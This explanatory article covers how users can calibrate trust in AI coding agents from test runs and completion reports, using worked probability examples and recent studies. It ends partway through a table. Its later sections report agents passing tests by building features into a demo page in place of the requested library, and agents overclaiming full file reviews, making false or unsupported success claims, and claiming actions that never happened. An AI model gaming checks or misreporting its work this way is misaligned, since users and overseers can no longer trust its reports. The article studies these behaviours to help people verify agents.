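# How users calibrate trust in AI coding agents from verification evidence

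## The decision a user faces when an agent says it is done

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Kiro, is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and completes software tasks with little step-by-step direction. The user describes a task, the agent works on it for minutes or hours, and then it sends a completion report, a message about what it did and whether it worked. The user then has to decide what to do with the result. To help, many agents attach verification evidence, which is anything an agent or tool offers to show that the work is correct, such as test runs, logs, screenshots, recordings or a review by another AI.

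Logic can partly determine how much such evidence should change a user's confidence, but only observation can show how it affects what people accept and check. There is little research on that effect. No known experiment has given people the same coding agent with and without its test runs displayed, so any answer has to draw on related experiments, surveys, usage data and practitioners' own accounts.

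### From request to completion report

Suppose a developer maintains the software for a small online shop. The bookkeeper complains that the monthly sales report leaves out orders from the last day of the month, and the developer passes the complaint to a coding agent. The agent finds the line that selects only orders dated before the last day. It changes "before" to "on or before", runs some tests and reports back.

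An automated test is a short piece of code that runs other code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Bender's *Testing Overview*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, gives a simple example in which a test has a calculator program subtract 5 from 2 and checks that the answer is −3. For the shop, a test might create an order dated 31 March, request the March report and check that the order appears in it. A test suite is a project's collection of tests, often hundreds or thousands, which the project keeps and reruns as the code changes. Programs also write logs as they run, which are text records with a line for each event or error. When a command finishes, it returns an exit code, a number that by convention is zero for success.

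In a team, the agent's change usually goes into a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that someone must approve before it joins the shared code. *About pull requests*, in the documentation of the code-hosting service GitHub, lists the parts: a description with discussion, the sequence of saved versions, a line-by-line view of what changed, and the results of automated checks. Many of those checks come from continuous integration, in which a server builds the software and runs the tests whenever someone submits a change. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, a change that passes every test is ready for a team member to review or for merging into the shared code, so the user still has to decide which to do. Google, in the same book, defines code review as someone other than the author reading a change, and essentially every change at Google goes through it.

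Many people who use AI to write code probably receive the agent's completion report without a team process to check the work. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts in which scientists described one recent programming task and how they judged the AI's output. Of these accounts, 52.8 per cent mentioned running the code, 3 per cent mentioned automated tests and 2 per cent mentioned review by another person. The accounts are recollections from 2025, and the scientists may have done more than they wrote down.

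### Two reports on the same work

The shop's agent could send a bare report: "Done. The monthly report now includes orders from the last day." Or it could send a documented one, with the file and line it changed, the test command it ran, a new test that failed before the change and passed after it, a test suite result with 214 passes and no failures, and a review by a second AI that found no problem.

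Either report could come with the same change, and that change could be wrong. Suppose the shop stores each order with a date and time, and the software reads "31 March" as midnight at the start of that day. The agent's fix then includes an order placed exactly at midnight but still leaves out every order placed later that day. The agent's test passed because it used an order with a date but no time, which the software also reads as midnight. Every line of the documented report is true, but the bookkeeper's figures are still too low. How much a passed test should raise the user's estimate that the change is correct depends on which faults would have made the test fail.

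The documented report also mixes the agent's statements with material from the work record, and the two look alike on screen. "I ran the tests and they all passed" is a statement by the agent. The work record is the stored trace of the agent's commands, outputs, exit codes, file changes and code versions. The software around the agent can save that trace automatically, so its accuracy need not depend on the agent's account. A line such as "214 passed" in a message remains a statement until the user can open the stored output behind it and see which version of the code the tests ran on.

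Nobody can read the whole trace of a long task. Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* that developers should stop trying to inspect everything an agent produces and ask whether there is enough justification for relying on it. They want tools that summarize the agent's main decisions, assumptions and risks, and link the finished code back to the requirements and intermediate steps. Theirs is a vision paper and does not test the idea. The links seem to matter most, since without them the user has to take the summary on trust, just like the agent's statement that it is done.

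A work record shows what happened, but the tests it records may be weak. An independent check adds evidence that did not come from the agent that wrote the code. When the continuous-integration server reruns the agent's own tests, only the result is independent, because the agent still chose what to test. If the developer compares the new March report with the payment provider's list of March payments, both the test and its result are independent of the agent.

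### Trust and reliance

Researchers studied this problem in autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers long before coding agents existed. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and gave up their benefits. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had already called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". Users of coding agents overrely when they accept faulty work and underrely when they reject or needlessly recheck correct work.

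Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse of automation to false alarms, which often occurred because designers had ignored how rare the real event was. Software teams face a similar problem with flaky tests, which sometimes fail when nothing is wrong. Bender warns that engineers lose trust in an unreliable test suite and start working around it, so a bad suite can be worse than none.

Lee and See separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. For coding agents, it is easier to define trust more narrowly, as the user's belief about how likely the agent's work is to be correct. Reliance is then whether the user accepts the work, checks it further or rejects it. Trust influences reliance, but so do time pressure, effort, workload and self-confidence. A developer with a deadline may accept work she doubts. She may also be 95 per cent sure of a change to the payment code and check it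 anyway, because a mistake there would be expensive. Predicting her behaviour from a questionnaire about trust would give the wrong answer in both cases.

Trust does not necessarily come from evidence, either. The scientists in O'Brien and colleagues' study also rated their confidence in their own evaluation of the AI's output. This confidence had no reliable association with the checks they reported. It was more closely associated with their ratings of the tool's ability to do the job and of their own ability to do it without AI. Each scientist rated a single remembered episode, and the ratings cannot establish causation, but they do not support the idea that checking more makes people more confident.

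Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See add two other properties. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how closely it attaches to a particular function or moment. If an agent's work is correct four times in five, a user who gives every task an 80 per cent chance of being correct is right on average but can't tell which tasks went wrong. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, make the same point about automatic scores. A checker that always returns the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding about any one answer. Experience with an agent can teach a user its average success rate, but the user needs evidence about the current task to judge whether it was done correctly.

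The aim, then, is calibrated reliance: reliance that rises and falls with the actual correctness of the work.

### Why an acceptance rate is not enough

Tool makers can easily count how often users accept an agent's work, but that count is a poor measure of calibration. Suppose four users each decide whether to accept the same 100 pieces of work, of which 80 are correct and 20 are faulty.

| User | Work accepted | Catch rate (faulty work rejected) | Over-rejection rate (correct work rejected) |
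|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every case correctly | 80 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
| Rejects one in five at random | 80 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a user can tell faulty work from correct work, since the perfect judge and the random rejecter have the same one. The catch rate alone doesn't either, since a user who rejects everything catches all the faulty work. Showing this requires both the catch rate and the rate at which the user rejects correct work. When the two are equal, as in the last three rows, the user's decisions carry no information about correctness.

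Researchers on AI advice have also begun to measure reliance according to whether the advice was right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports experiments in which people gave their own answer before seeing an AI's. It counts over-reliance only when the AI was wrong and the person switched to its answer, and under-reliance only when the AI was right and the person did not switch. Users of coding agents seldom have an answer of their own to switch from, but over-reliance can still be measured only over cases where the agent was wrong, and under-reliance only over cases where it was right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies selected from 729 search results, excluding those that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching. They point out that people who accept every suggestion from a highly accurate system will perform well without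 telling good advice from bad.

That objection can also apply to a measure designed for coding agents. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's verifiability as the expected agreement between the user's judgement of the work and its true correctness, with accuracy as one possible way to score agreement. The user who accepts everything judges 80 of the 100 tasks above correctly. A more careful user who catches 10 of the 20 faults but wrongly rejects 12 correct pieces of work judges only 78 correctly, so she scores lower on accuracy even though she stopped half the faults.

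Checking also takes time, which neither rate measures, so Kiyani and colleagues report how often the time-consuming check is run, alongside the rates of wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection. Those two rates require someone to establish which work was actually faulty, which is presumably why overall acceptance rates are so much more common.

### When a further check pays

Whether the developer should look further depends on three quantities: the probability *p* that the work contains a fault, the loss *L* from missing it, and the cost *C* of the check. If the check always finds the fault, it pays when

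*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose the comparison with the payment provider's list takes 20 minutes and always reveals a missing order. Suppose also that a missed fault takes 180 minutes longer to deal with later than to repair today, because the bookkeeper has to reissue reports and the developer has to find the cause again. The check is then worth doing if the probability of a fault is above 20/180, or about 11 per cent. At 5 per cent, accepting the work unchecked adds an average of 9 minutes of later work, which is less than the check would take. At 20 per cent it adds 36 minutes, so the check is worth doing.

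Real checks miss things. If the comparison found only half of all faults, the benefit would halve and the threshold would double to about 22 per cent. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build this into an economic model of a worker who hands tasks to an AI and chooses how much effort to put into checking. With effort *s*, the gain from checking is

(1 − *p*ₐ) × [(*b* + *ℓ*) × *p*_w − *C*_w] × *φ*(*s*) − *C*_v(*s*).

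1 − *p*ₐ is the chance that the AI got the task wrong. The square bracket is the value of catching the error. It equals the sum of the benefit *b* of success and the avoided loss *ℓ* from failure, multiplied by the chance *p*_w that the worker then does the task correctly, minus the cost *C*_w of redoing it. *φ*(*s*) is the chance that effort *s* finds the error, and *C*_v(*s*) is the cost of that effort. Checking finds the most in the first minutes and less later, so even a diligent worker stops at some point.

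In the model, a rational person can also check less than is best for the group. Suppose the developer bears only 60 of the 180 minutes and the bookkeeper bears the rest. The developer's threshold is then 20/60, or 33 per cent. At a fault probability of 20 per cent, she saves time by skipping the check, but the shop as a whole loses time. Huang and colleagues also find that small differences in checking ability can abruptly shift workers from delegating with checks to delegating without them. This result comes from a model, not from observing workers, but it is a reason not to attribute every skipped check to laziness or misplaced trust.

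The developer can also reject the work without checking it. If discarding correct work wastes 60 minutes, rejecting is better than checking when the probability of a fault exceeds two thirds, because the expected waste is then less than the 20 minutes a check takes. The developer should therefore accept the work when that probability is below 11 per cent, reject it above 67 per cent, and check it in between. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy has this two-threshold form when the quick signal is calibrated. At each value of the signal, the user takes whichever of the three options has the lowest expected loss.

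Verification evidence can change both *p* and *C*. If the developer puts the risk at 20 per cent after a bare report and a convincing test result brings it down to 8 per cent, the expected loss drops from 36 minutes to about 14 and she can reasonably accept the work. A failed test would give her more reason to check. Now suppose the agent supplies the March orders already lined up against the payment provider's list, so that the comparison takes 5 minutes. The threshold falls to under 3 per cent, and a check is worth making even at a risk of 8 per cent. A display of test results may have both effects, giving the user some reason to check less because it is reassuring and some reason to check more because it makes checking easier.

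Tests may not make an agent's work easier to check. Bender holds that they do, because a reviewer can see that each case has a passing test and need not work through it mentally. Wang and colleagues object that when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the user also has to read the tests to find out whether they capture what she wanted. They can both be right, because Bender is describing tests that a colleague has written with some care and a reviewer who already knows what the code is for. An agent that adds two hundred tests of its own may leave the reviewer with more to read.

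If evidence moves *p* further than it should, the developer can miss a fault like the shop's midnight one. After the bare report, she keeps *p* at 20 per cent, spends 20 minutes on the comparison and finds the missing orders. After the documented report, she lowers *p* to 8 per cent and accepts the work, and the bookkeeper finds the missing orders at the end of the month.

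## What a passing test tells the user

A passing test is strong evidence that the work is correct if faulty work usually fails the test, but almost no evidence if faulty work passes nearly as often as correct work.

### The updating rule

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives how far a pass should move the developer's estimate. It is simplest to write with odds, meaning the chance that the work is correct divided by the chance that it is faulty:

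odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if correct) / P(pass if faulty).

*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on reliable problem-solving, proves this for any check that accepts or rejects a piece of work. Suppose the shop's developer knows from experience that 70 per cent of the agent's work on tasks like hers is correct. Of 1,000 pieces, 700 are correct and 300 are faulty. If 95 per cent of the correct work and 20 per cent of the faulty work pass a test, 665 correct pieces and 60 faulty ones pass. Work that passes therefore has a 665 in 725 chance of being correct, or about 92 per cent. The rule gives the same answer, since the odds start at 70/30, or 2.33, and multiplying them by 95/20, or 4.75, gives about 11 to 1.

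The table applies the rule to three kinds of evidence, using illustrative probabilities throughout. The first row covers a discriminating test, which fails on the faulty code and passes on the corrected code. In the last row, a "pass" means the agent said it succeeded.

| Evidence | P(pass if correct) | P(pass if faulty) | Ratio | Chance correct after a pass | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
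| Discriminating test | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 92% | 8% |
| Test that almost everything passes | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 71% | 29% |
| Bare claim of success | 0.98 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 73% | 27% |

The 20-minute comparison with the payment provider's list is worth making when the chance of a fault is above 11 per cent. The developer can skip it and accept the work if the discriminating test passes. If she has only a pass from the weak test or the agent's bare claim, she should still make the comparison, just as she should with no evidence. To lower the chance of a fault from 30 per cent to 11 per cent, a pass must be at least 3.4 times as likely from correct work as from faulty work. The bare claim is slightly stronger evidence than the weak test only because of the assumption that the agent admits failure on 15 per cent of its faulty work.

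Each additional pass multiplies the odds of correct work again only if the tests can go wrong independently. Passing two independent tests like the one in the first row would raise the chance of correct work from 70 to 98 per cent. But if the second test uses the same kind of order as the first, any faulty fix that got past the first will also get past the second, and the chance stays at 92 per cent. The 214 passes in the shop agent's documented report are therefore not 214 separate pieces of evidence.

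A passing test can even make it slightly less likely that the code is correct. *CVeDRL* (2026), a paper on training models to check code, gives a simplified model in which a pass raises the probability of correctness only if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*), where *p* is the chance that a generated test expects the right result and *r* is the chance that it reaches the fault. With *p* at 90 per cent and *r* at 5 per cent, correct code passes 90 per cent of the time and faulty code 95.5 per cent. The model assumes that faulty code passes any test with a wrong expected result. This assumption is strong in general, but it fits a test whose expected result the agent copied from the code's own output.

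Measured ratios can be close to the one in the table's second row. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software in successive stages, the agent's own last test passed in 73.8 per cent of stages. Of those stages, 52.7 per cent also passed the benchmark's tests that were hidden from the agent, compared with 50.4 per cent of all stages. These figures give a ratio of about 1.1, which would raise the shop developer's confidence from 70 to 72 per cent. A failing test was also weak evidence, since 45.2 per cent of the stages that ended with one still passed the hidden tests.

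### Replaying the agent's checks on the buggy code

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, examined individual passing tests to find out which could have exposed the bug. They gave 110 tasks for fixing reported bugs, drawn from 64 code repositories, to an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol. They planned six runs per task and completed 643 of the 660.

In every run, they recorded each check the agent made after its first edit to the software, along with the exact state of the files. They separated the agent's test files from its changes to the software so that they could run its tests on the original code without its fix. Then they reran each check on three versions: the original buggy code, the agent's code at the time of the check, and the code with the project developers' own fix.

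Of the 3,730 checks recorded, 797 had not passed, 15 gave a different result when rerun, and 370 could not run properly on one of the other versions, for instance because the test called a function that existed only in the agent's fix. That left 2,548 comparable passes.

| On the buggy code | On the developers' fix | Passes | What the pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 1,007 (39.5%) | The check detects the bug and accepts the developers' fix |
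| Fails | Fails | 370 (14.5%) | The check detects a difference, but would reject the developers' fix |
| Passes | Passes | 1,141 (44.8%) | The agent has not broken what the check covers |
| Passes | Fails | 30 (1.2%) | The buggy code satisfies the check and the developers' fix does not |

The last two rows make up 46.0 per cent of the comparable passes, and those passes don't show whether the agent fixed the bug. In the shop example, a test that checks whether the March report runs and returns a list of orders would belong in the third row. Knowing that the report still runs is useful, but it also ran before the fix.

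Most runs contained both passes that could have exposed the bug and passes that could not. Among the baseline runs, in which the agent worked without feedback from the researchers, 72.9 per cent had at least one pass from a check that failed on the buggy code. But in 23.8 per cent, the agent submitted a fix although none of its comparable passes could have exposed the bug. A user who reads "all tests pass" at the end of such a run learns nothing about the bug from the tests.

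The kind of evidence was also somewhat related to whether the fix was correct. Xu and Wu tried to predict which fixes would pass the benchmark's official tests. Using only information about the task, their predictions ranked a successful run above an unsuccessful one 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the quality of the agent's checks raised this to 69 per cent. This is only an association, and easy bugs may be easier both to test and to fix. The classification also treats the developers' fix as the standard, which is a problem where that fix was incomplete or a different fix would have worked as well.

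### Telling the agent that its test proves little

In the same study, Xu and Wu tested whether agents produce better evidence when they learn how much their passing checks show. They ran every task under three conditions. In the baseline, the agent received no messages. In the second, each new passing check triggered a general reminder that a pass may cover only part of the reported issue. In the third, the researchers' software immediately reran each new passing check on the buggy code and reported to the agent whether it passed there too.

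The share of runs that ended with only uninformative passes was 23.8 per cent in the baseline, 21.4 per cent with the reminder and 13.6 per cent with the replay result. In comparisons of runs on the same task, the replay result lowered the share by 7.8 percentage points relative to the reminder, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 12.9. Before the experiment, the researchers had set 10 points as the smallest effect that would matter in practice. The estimated reduction is smaller than that, though the interval includes it. The replays took a median of only 11 seconds per run.

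Better evidence did not detectably improve the fixes. The agent solved 65.9 per cent of tasks in the baseline, 66.0 per cent with the reminder and 66.8 per cent with the replay result. This agrees with *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared the same repair agents with and without the ability to run code. The outcome was the same in 547 of 600 comparisons. An agent can apparently write a better test for a fix that was already right, or fail to repair a wrong one after a test has exposed it.

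Two smaller replications, each on 20 of the tasks, gave weaker results. In the first, the agent had to plan first and verify before submitting. Only 8.3 per cent of baseline runs ended with uninformative passes alone, compared with 18.9 per cent for the same tasks in the main experiment, so feedback could improve few runs. The second replication used another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and its baseline figure was 40.5 per cent. The general reminder lowered this by 7.5 points. Adding the replay result had no detectable further effect, although the interval around the estimate of that effect was very wide. Both models come from OpenAI, and all the tasks come from two benchmarks of Python software.

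The spread from 8 to 41 per cent also matters to users, because a discount learned from one agent's passes may be badly wrong for another's. The experiment can't show whether users would make better decisions if they saw the replay results, because only the agent received them. But those results do seem to be what a user needs, because if a test passes on the buggy code, she knows it belongs in the second row of the probability table.

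### Tests written after the code

Weak tests have several causes, and the best studied is that the agent writes the test after the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five language models had written for three sets of small programming tasks. They left out programs that crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests, and kept the fault that was hardest to detect for each task. Each model then wrote tests either in a fresh conversation that contained only the task description or in one where it appeared to have just written the faulty code. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

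Tests written from the description alone detected about 25 per cent of the faults, and tests written after the code about 14 per cent. All five models did worse after seeing the code. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not remove the disadvantage, and neither the number of tests nor their coverage explained it. Coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during testing, was between 95 and 99 per cent in both cases. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that coverage can be high while detection is low because a test can run a line of code without checking whether its result is right.

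Even 25 per cent is low, partly because the researchers had selected faults that are hard to find. At these detection rates, and if correct code passes 98 per cent of the time, a pass would raise the developer's 70 per cent to about 73 per cent when the agent wrote the tests after the code, and to about 75 per cent when it wrote them from the description. The gain from writing the tests separately is far too small to replace the comparison with the payment provider.

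Seeing faulty code may affect a model's tests more than having written that code. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), eleven models wrote tests from correct or incorrect code. On 41 real-world examples, tests written from correct code found 13.5 per cent of the bugs, compared with 7.1 per cent for tests written from incorrect code. The models were less likely to be misled by their own faulty code than by faulty code from elsewhere. Asking a different model to write the tests would therefore not solve the problem if that model sees the same faulty code.

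Hiding the code also doesn't help when the agent has misunderstood the task. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes and revises tests and code together. In most of the system's failures, the final code passed the tests the system wrote but failed the project's held-out tests. The shop agent assumed that an order has a date but no time, and it could have made the same mistake in a test written before the fix.

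Some agent-written tests barely check results. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined test files in pull requests by several coding agents. The share of new test files with strong checks on the program's behaviour ranged from 18 to 67 per cent, depending on the agent. A user learns little about the quality of test files by counting them or seeing that a pull request includes some.

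### Stand-ins for real components

Agents also write tests in which a stand-in, usually called a mock, replaces a real component such as a database or a payment service. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, and human developers use them all the time. But a test with a mock shows only that the code works with the mock. If the shop agent replaced the order database with a mock whose orders had dates but no times, the test would no longer reveal the midnight fault, even though the shop would still have it.

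*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examines more than 1.2 million commits, or saved sets of changes, made in 2025 in 2,168 repositories. The researchers identified agents' commits by their listed authors and found mocks by searching the added test code for names such as "mock", "stub" and "fake". Among commits that changed tests, 36 per cent of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26 per cent of the rest.

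Part of that gap comes from differences between projects. In repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median shares were 36 and 28 per cent, which Hora and Robbes class as a small effect. In repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, they were 27 and 24 per cent, and the effect was negligible. The study did not measure whether the mocked tests missed more bugs. Its results give users a reason to check what a test mocks, but not to assume that an agent's tests rely on mocks much more than a colleague's.

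### Passing without delivering what the user asked for

A test can also be accurate and independent of the agent and still miss what the user wanted. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to use a different web framework to rebuild a data table, the kind that website users can sort and resize. The agents had to deliver the table as a library, a package of components that other programs can use. A library has no page to click on, so the researchers ran their 222 tests of the table's behaviour on a small demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

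The researchers ran two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one with a Claude model and one with a GPT model, three times under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other two, they could run the tests and see which ones failed, but could not read the test code. In one of these two, the instructions also warned the agents not to treat the tests as the goal.

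Agents without access to the tests delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. When agents had access, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161. But in 7 of the 11 high-scoring runs, the agent had put at least one of the table's main functions directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was missing or unused. To confirm this, the researchers disabled library functions and ran the tests again. In one GPT run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing function disabled. In a Claude run where the page used the library, 12 of the 29 failed after the same change.

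The other 4 high-scoring runs used their libraries properly and also scored 222, so a user could not tell from the score which kind of work she had received. The tests were good evidence about the table's behaviour but provided almost no evidence about the library, because the demonstration page worked either way. The study covered one task and 18 runs, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. A user can reduce the risk by listing what she asked for and checking, for each item, whether a test would fail if it were missing.

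### Whether better instructions help

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent to test properly. In *agentic testing*, the programmer Dan Luu (2026) compared 26 instructions, including "make no mistakes", the names of various testing methods and tools, and a condition with no testing advice. He also tried four longer sets of guidance. He had Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol write a program for Zstd, a data compression format. Luu ran each condition 80 times at each of two effort levels and counted how many programs passed every hidden test.

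No testing instruction did dramatically better than the others, and giving no testing advice did well above average. The agents mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway, or used the requested method superficially. When Luu told them to use Rust's standard test framework, they wrote 25 to 100 per cent more tests, depending on the effort level, without producing more correct programs.

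The agents' tests often used inputs that could not reveal a likely mistake. Zstd can split data into four streams, and agents tested this with four identical streams, so a program that mixed up the streams would still pass. Zstd also stores some data in reverse order, and agents tested that with input that reads the same in both directions. One agent wrote such a test even though it had identified the reversal as risky. The shop agent's test has the same weakness because its order is untimed.

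Agents scored best with short guidance that Luu wrote himself, which told them to think of likely mistakes and choose examples on which a program with those mistakes would give the wrong answer. He doubts that the guidance worked as intended, because the agents ignored much of it, and he warns against reading much into the ranking. In a later version of the post, *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, he reports similar results from 40 runs of each condition on an email protocol. These are quick experiments with few published details, but they suggest that naming a good method is not enough to get good tests.

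### Seeing the test fail first

The developer can run a new test on the old code to find out whether it detects the original bug. If the test passes there, it doesn't detect the bug and belongs with the 46 per cent. Programmers who practise test-driven development make this check routinely. They write a test, confirm that it fails, and then write code until it passes. Willison (2026) recommends asking coding agents to work this way and calls the request a succinct way to get better results.

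The test has to fail for the right reason. An agent's test of the March report might fail because it misspells the name of a file, and pass once the agent corrects the spelling. The instructions for agents in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tell them to rule out import errors and faulty test set-ups as causes of the failure. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a declared plan to write tests first from a failing run that took place. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on Martin Fowler's site, reports frequent cases of agents writing the code first or skipping the failing run. The user should therefore look for the failing output itself.

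Luu found that agents told to use test-driven development did worse than agents with no instruction, which seems to count against this advice. The agents given the instruction had failing tests before writing substantial code in 67 of 160 runs, compared with none of the 160 runs without it, and they wrote about twice as many tests. But Luu measured whether the programs were correct, not how much a user could learn from a passing test. His agents were also writing a program from nothing, and any test of a missing function fails at first. A failing run is much more informative for a bug fix, where the old code works except for the bug. For a new feature, the developer could instead put a likely mistake into the finished code and see whether the test fails. This is the idea behind mutation testing, which Luu's agents rarely carried out properly even when he asked for it.

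Sources also disagree about whether to write the test before or after the code. The programmer Yossi Kreinin, whom Luu quotes, suggests that someone who has seen the code knows better where it is likely to break. Konstantinou and colleagues found the opposite for language models, but on small tasks where a description may be all that a good test needs. Running the finished test on the old code works whether the test or the new code was written first.

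According to Wu and colleagues, a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code still leaves three questions unanswered. The test may cover only one example of what the user wanted. It may depend on details of one particular solution, as Xu and Wu found for the 370 passing checks that failed on both the buggy code and the developers' fix. The change may also have broken something else, so the older tests are still worth running even though they don't check for the bug.

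The shop agent's test failed before the change and passed after it, but the fix was still wrong. The failing run proved that the test could detect the original bug, but the agent had replaced that bug with a smaller one that the test missed. The value of a pass therefore depends on how many faulty fixes the test would catch. If 80 per cent of them would fail the test, a pass leaves an 8 per cent chance of a fault, as in the first row of the probability table. If half of them are partial fixes that pass, the chance is about 18 per cent, and the developer should make the comparison after all.

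A test with an order placed at 3 p.m. on 31 March would have exposed the smaller bug. The developer could add one in a few minutes if she remembers that the shop records the time of each order.

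## When the completion report goes beyond the record

Often the user sees only the agent's message that the work is done, without any tests. She has to trust that the agent took the steps it describes and read the results correctly. She also has to trust that those results come from the right version of the software and justify the agent's conclusion. An agent can get any one of these wrong and the rest right.

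Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, call a claim unfaithful if the agent's own records contradict it or do not support it. An unfaithful claim is different from faulty work, since an agent can truthfully report that it failed or deliver correct code while claiming a check it never ran.

### How often reports contain unsupported claims

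Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and kept 435 reports, at most one per session. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool output before it, and a second verified the labels. They did not label a claim unfaithful just because a test was missing.

Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24 per cent) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The automated detector's reported accuracy rates imply that 484 of 2,356 individual claims, about a fifth, were false or unsupported. The share of reports is higher because a report usually makes several claims, and it is counted if any one of them is false or unsupported.

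The 37 per cent figure may not hold outside this sample, which comes from developers who chose to publish their logs and includes no company code. Yang and colleagues also could not tell from the records whether some claims were true, and they counted a report as having no problems if its only problem was in such a claim.

The study builds on a larger one, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what an agent had done. It found 16,118 such episodes, of which 22.58 per cent involved inaccurate self-reporting. This is a share of problems, not of reports, so it is not comparable with the 37 per cent. In one episode, a developer asked the agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was complete and working. The agent answered that 10 out of 10 parts were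 in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, such episodes became rarer relative to the number of user messages, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. Part of that growth may come from a shift towards command-line agents, where inaccurate self-reporting was more common than in code editors. The increase was not statistically significant within either setting alone.

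Of the 1,504 episodes of all kinds that ended in a visible resolution, 91.49 per cent were resolved only after the developer objected, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99 per cent. The method finds only problems that developers raised, so it would miss errors that agents fixed before anyone noticed. Still, an agent will probably not withdraw a false claim unless the user objects.

### What a bare claim of success is worth

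The probability table assumed that an agent admits failure on 15 per cent of its faulty work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents running twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set was small enough for the model to take in whole. The researchers then checked the work record for which files the agent had read, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

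In 67.9 per cent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. It admitted this in 152 (19.6 per cent) of those incomplete runs, did not mention it in 27.5 per cent, and explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8 per cent. Of the 988 runs in which the agent did not admit to leaving files unread, 622 had at least one unread file.

If the shop's agent disclosed faulty work as often as these agents disclosed incomplete reviews, its bare claim of success would raise the developer's confidence from 70 to 74 per cent. Claude Opus 5 disclosed 41 per cent of its incomplete reviews, a rate that would raise her confidence to 79 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Luna disclosed 4 per cent, which would leave it at 70. Even the highest disclosure rate of any model would leave her below the 89 per cent at which she could skip the comparison with the payment provider's list.

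An admission of failure is much stronger evidence. The table assumes that the agent reports failure on 2 per cent of its correct work and 15 per cent of its faulty work, so an admission would lower her confidence from 70 to 24 per cent.

The false claims in the file reviews also hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8 per cent, but their users knew that something remained to be checked. The researchers used large, interconnected file sets because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates apply to demanding reviews and probably overstate the problem for a small bug fix.

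False claims may be rarer when someone else can see the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined older models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on simulated customer-service tasks. In the airline and retail tasks, nearly half of the failed runs ended with the agent claiming an action that had not happened. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the system, the share was 3 per cent. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that independent checking makes agents' claims more accurate.

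### How reports go wrong

To examine the errors more closely, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of claims. They started with 1,221 instances of inaccurate self-reporting identified by Tang and colleagues, and kept those in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had conceded. This left 339 claims whose error they could classify and 56 that they could not settle from the records.

| What went wrong | Claims | Example |
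|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent updated one form and reported that all changes were in place, but other controls on the page still worked the old way. |
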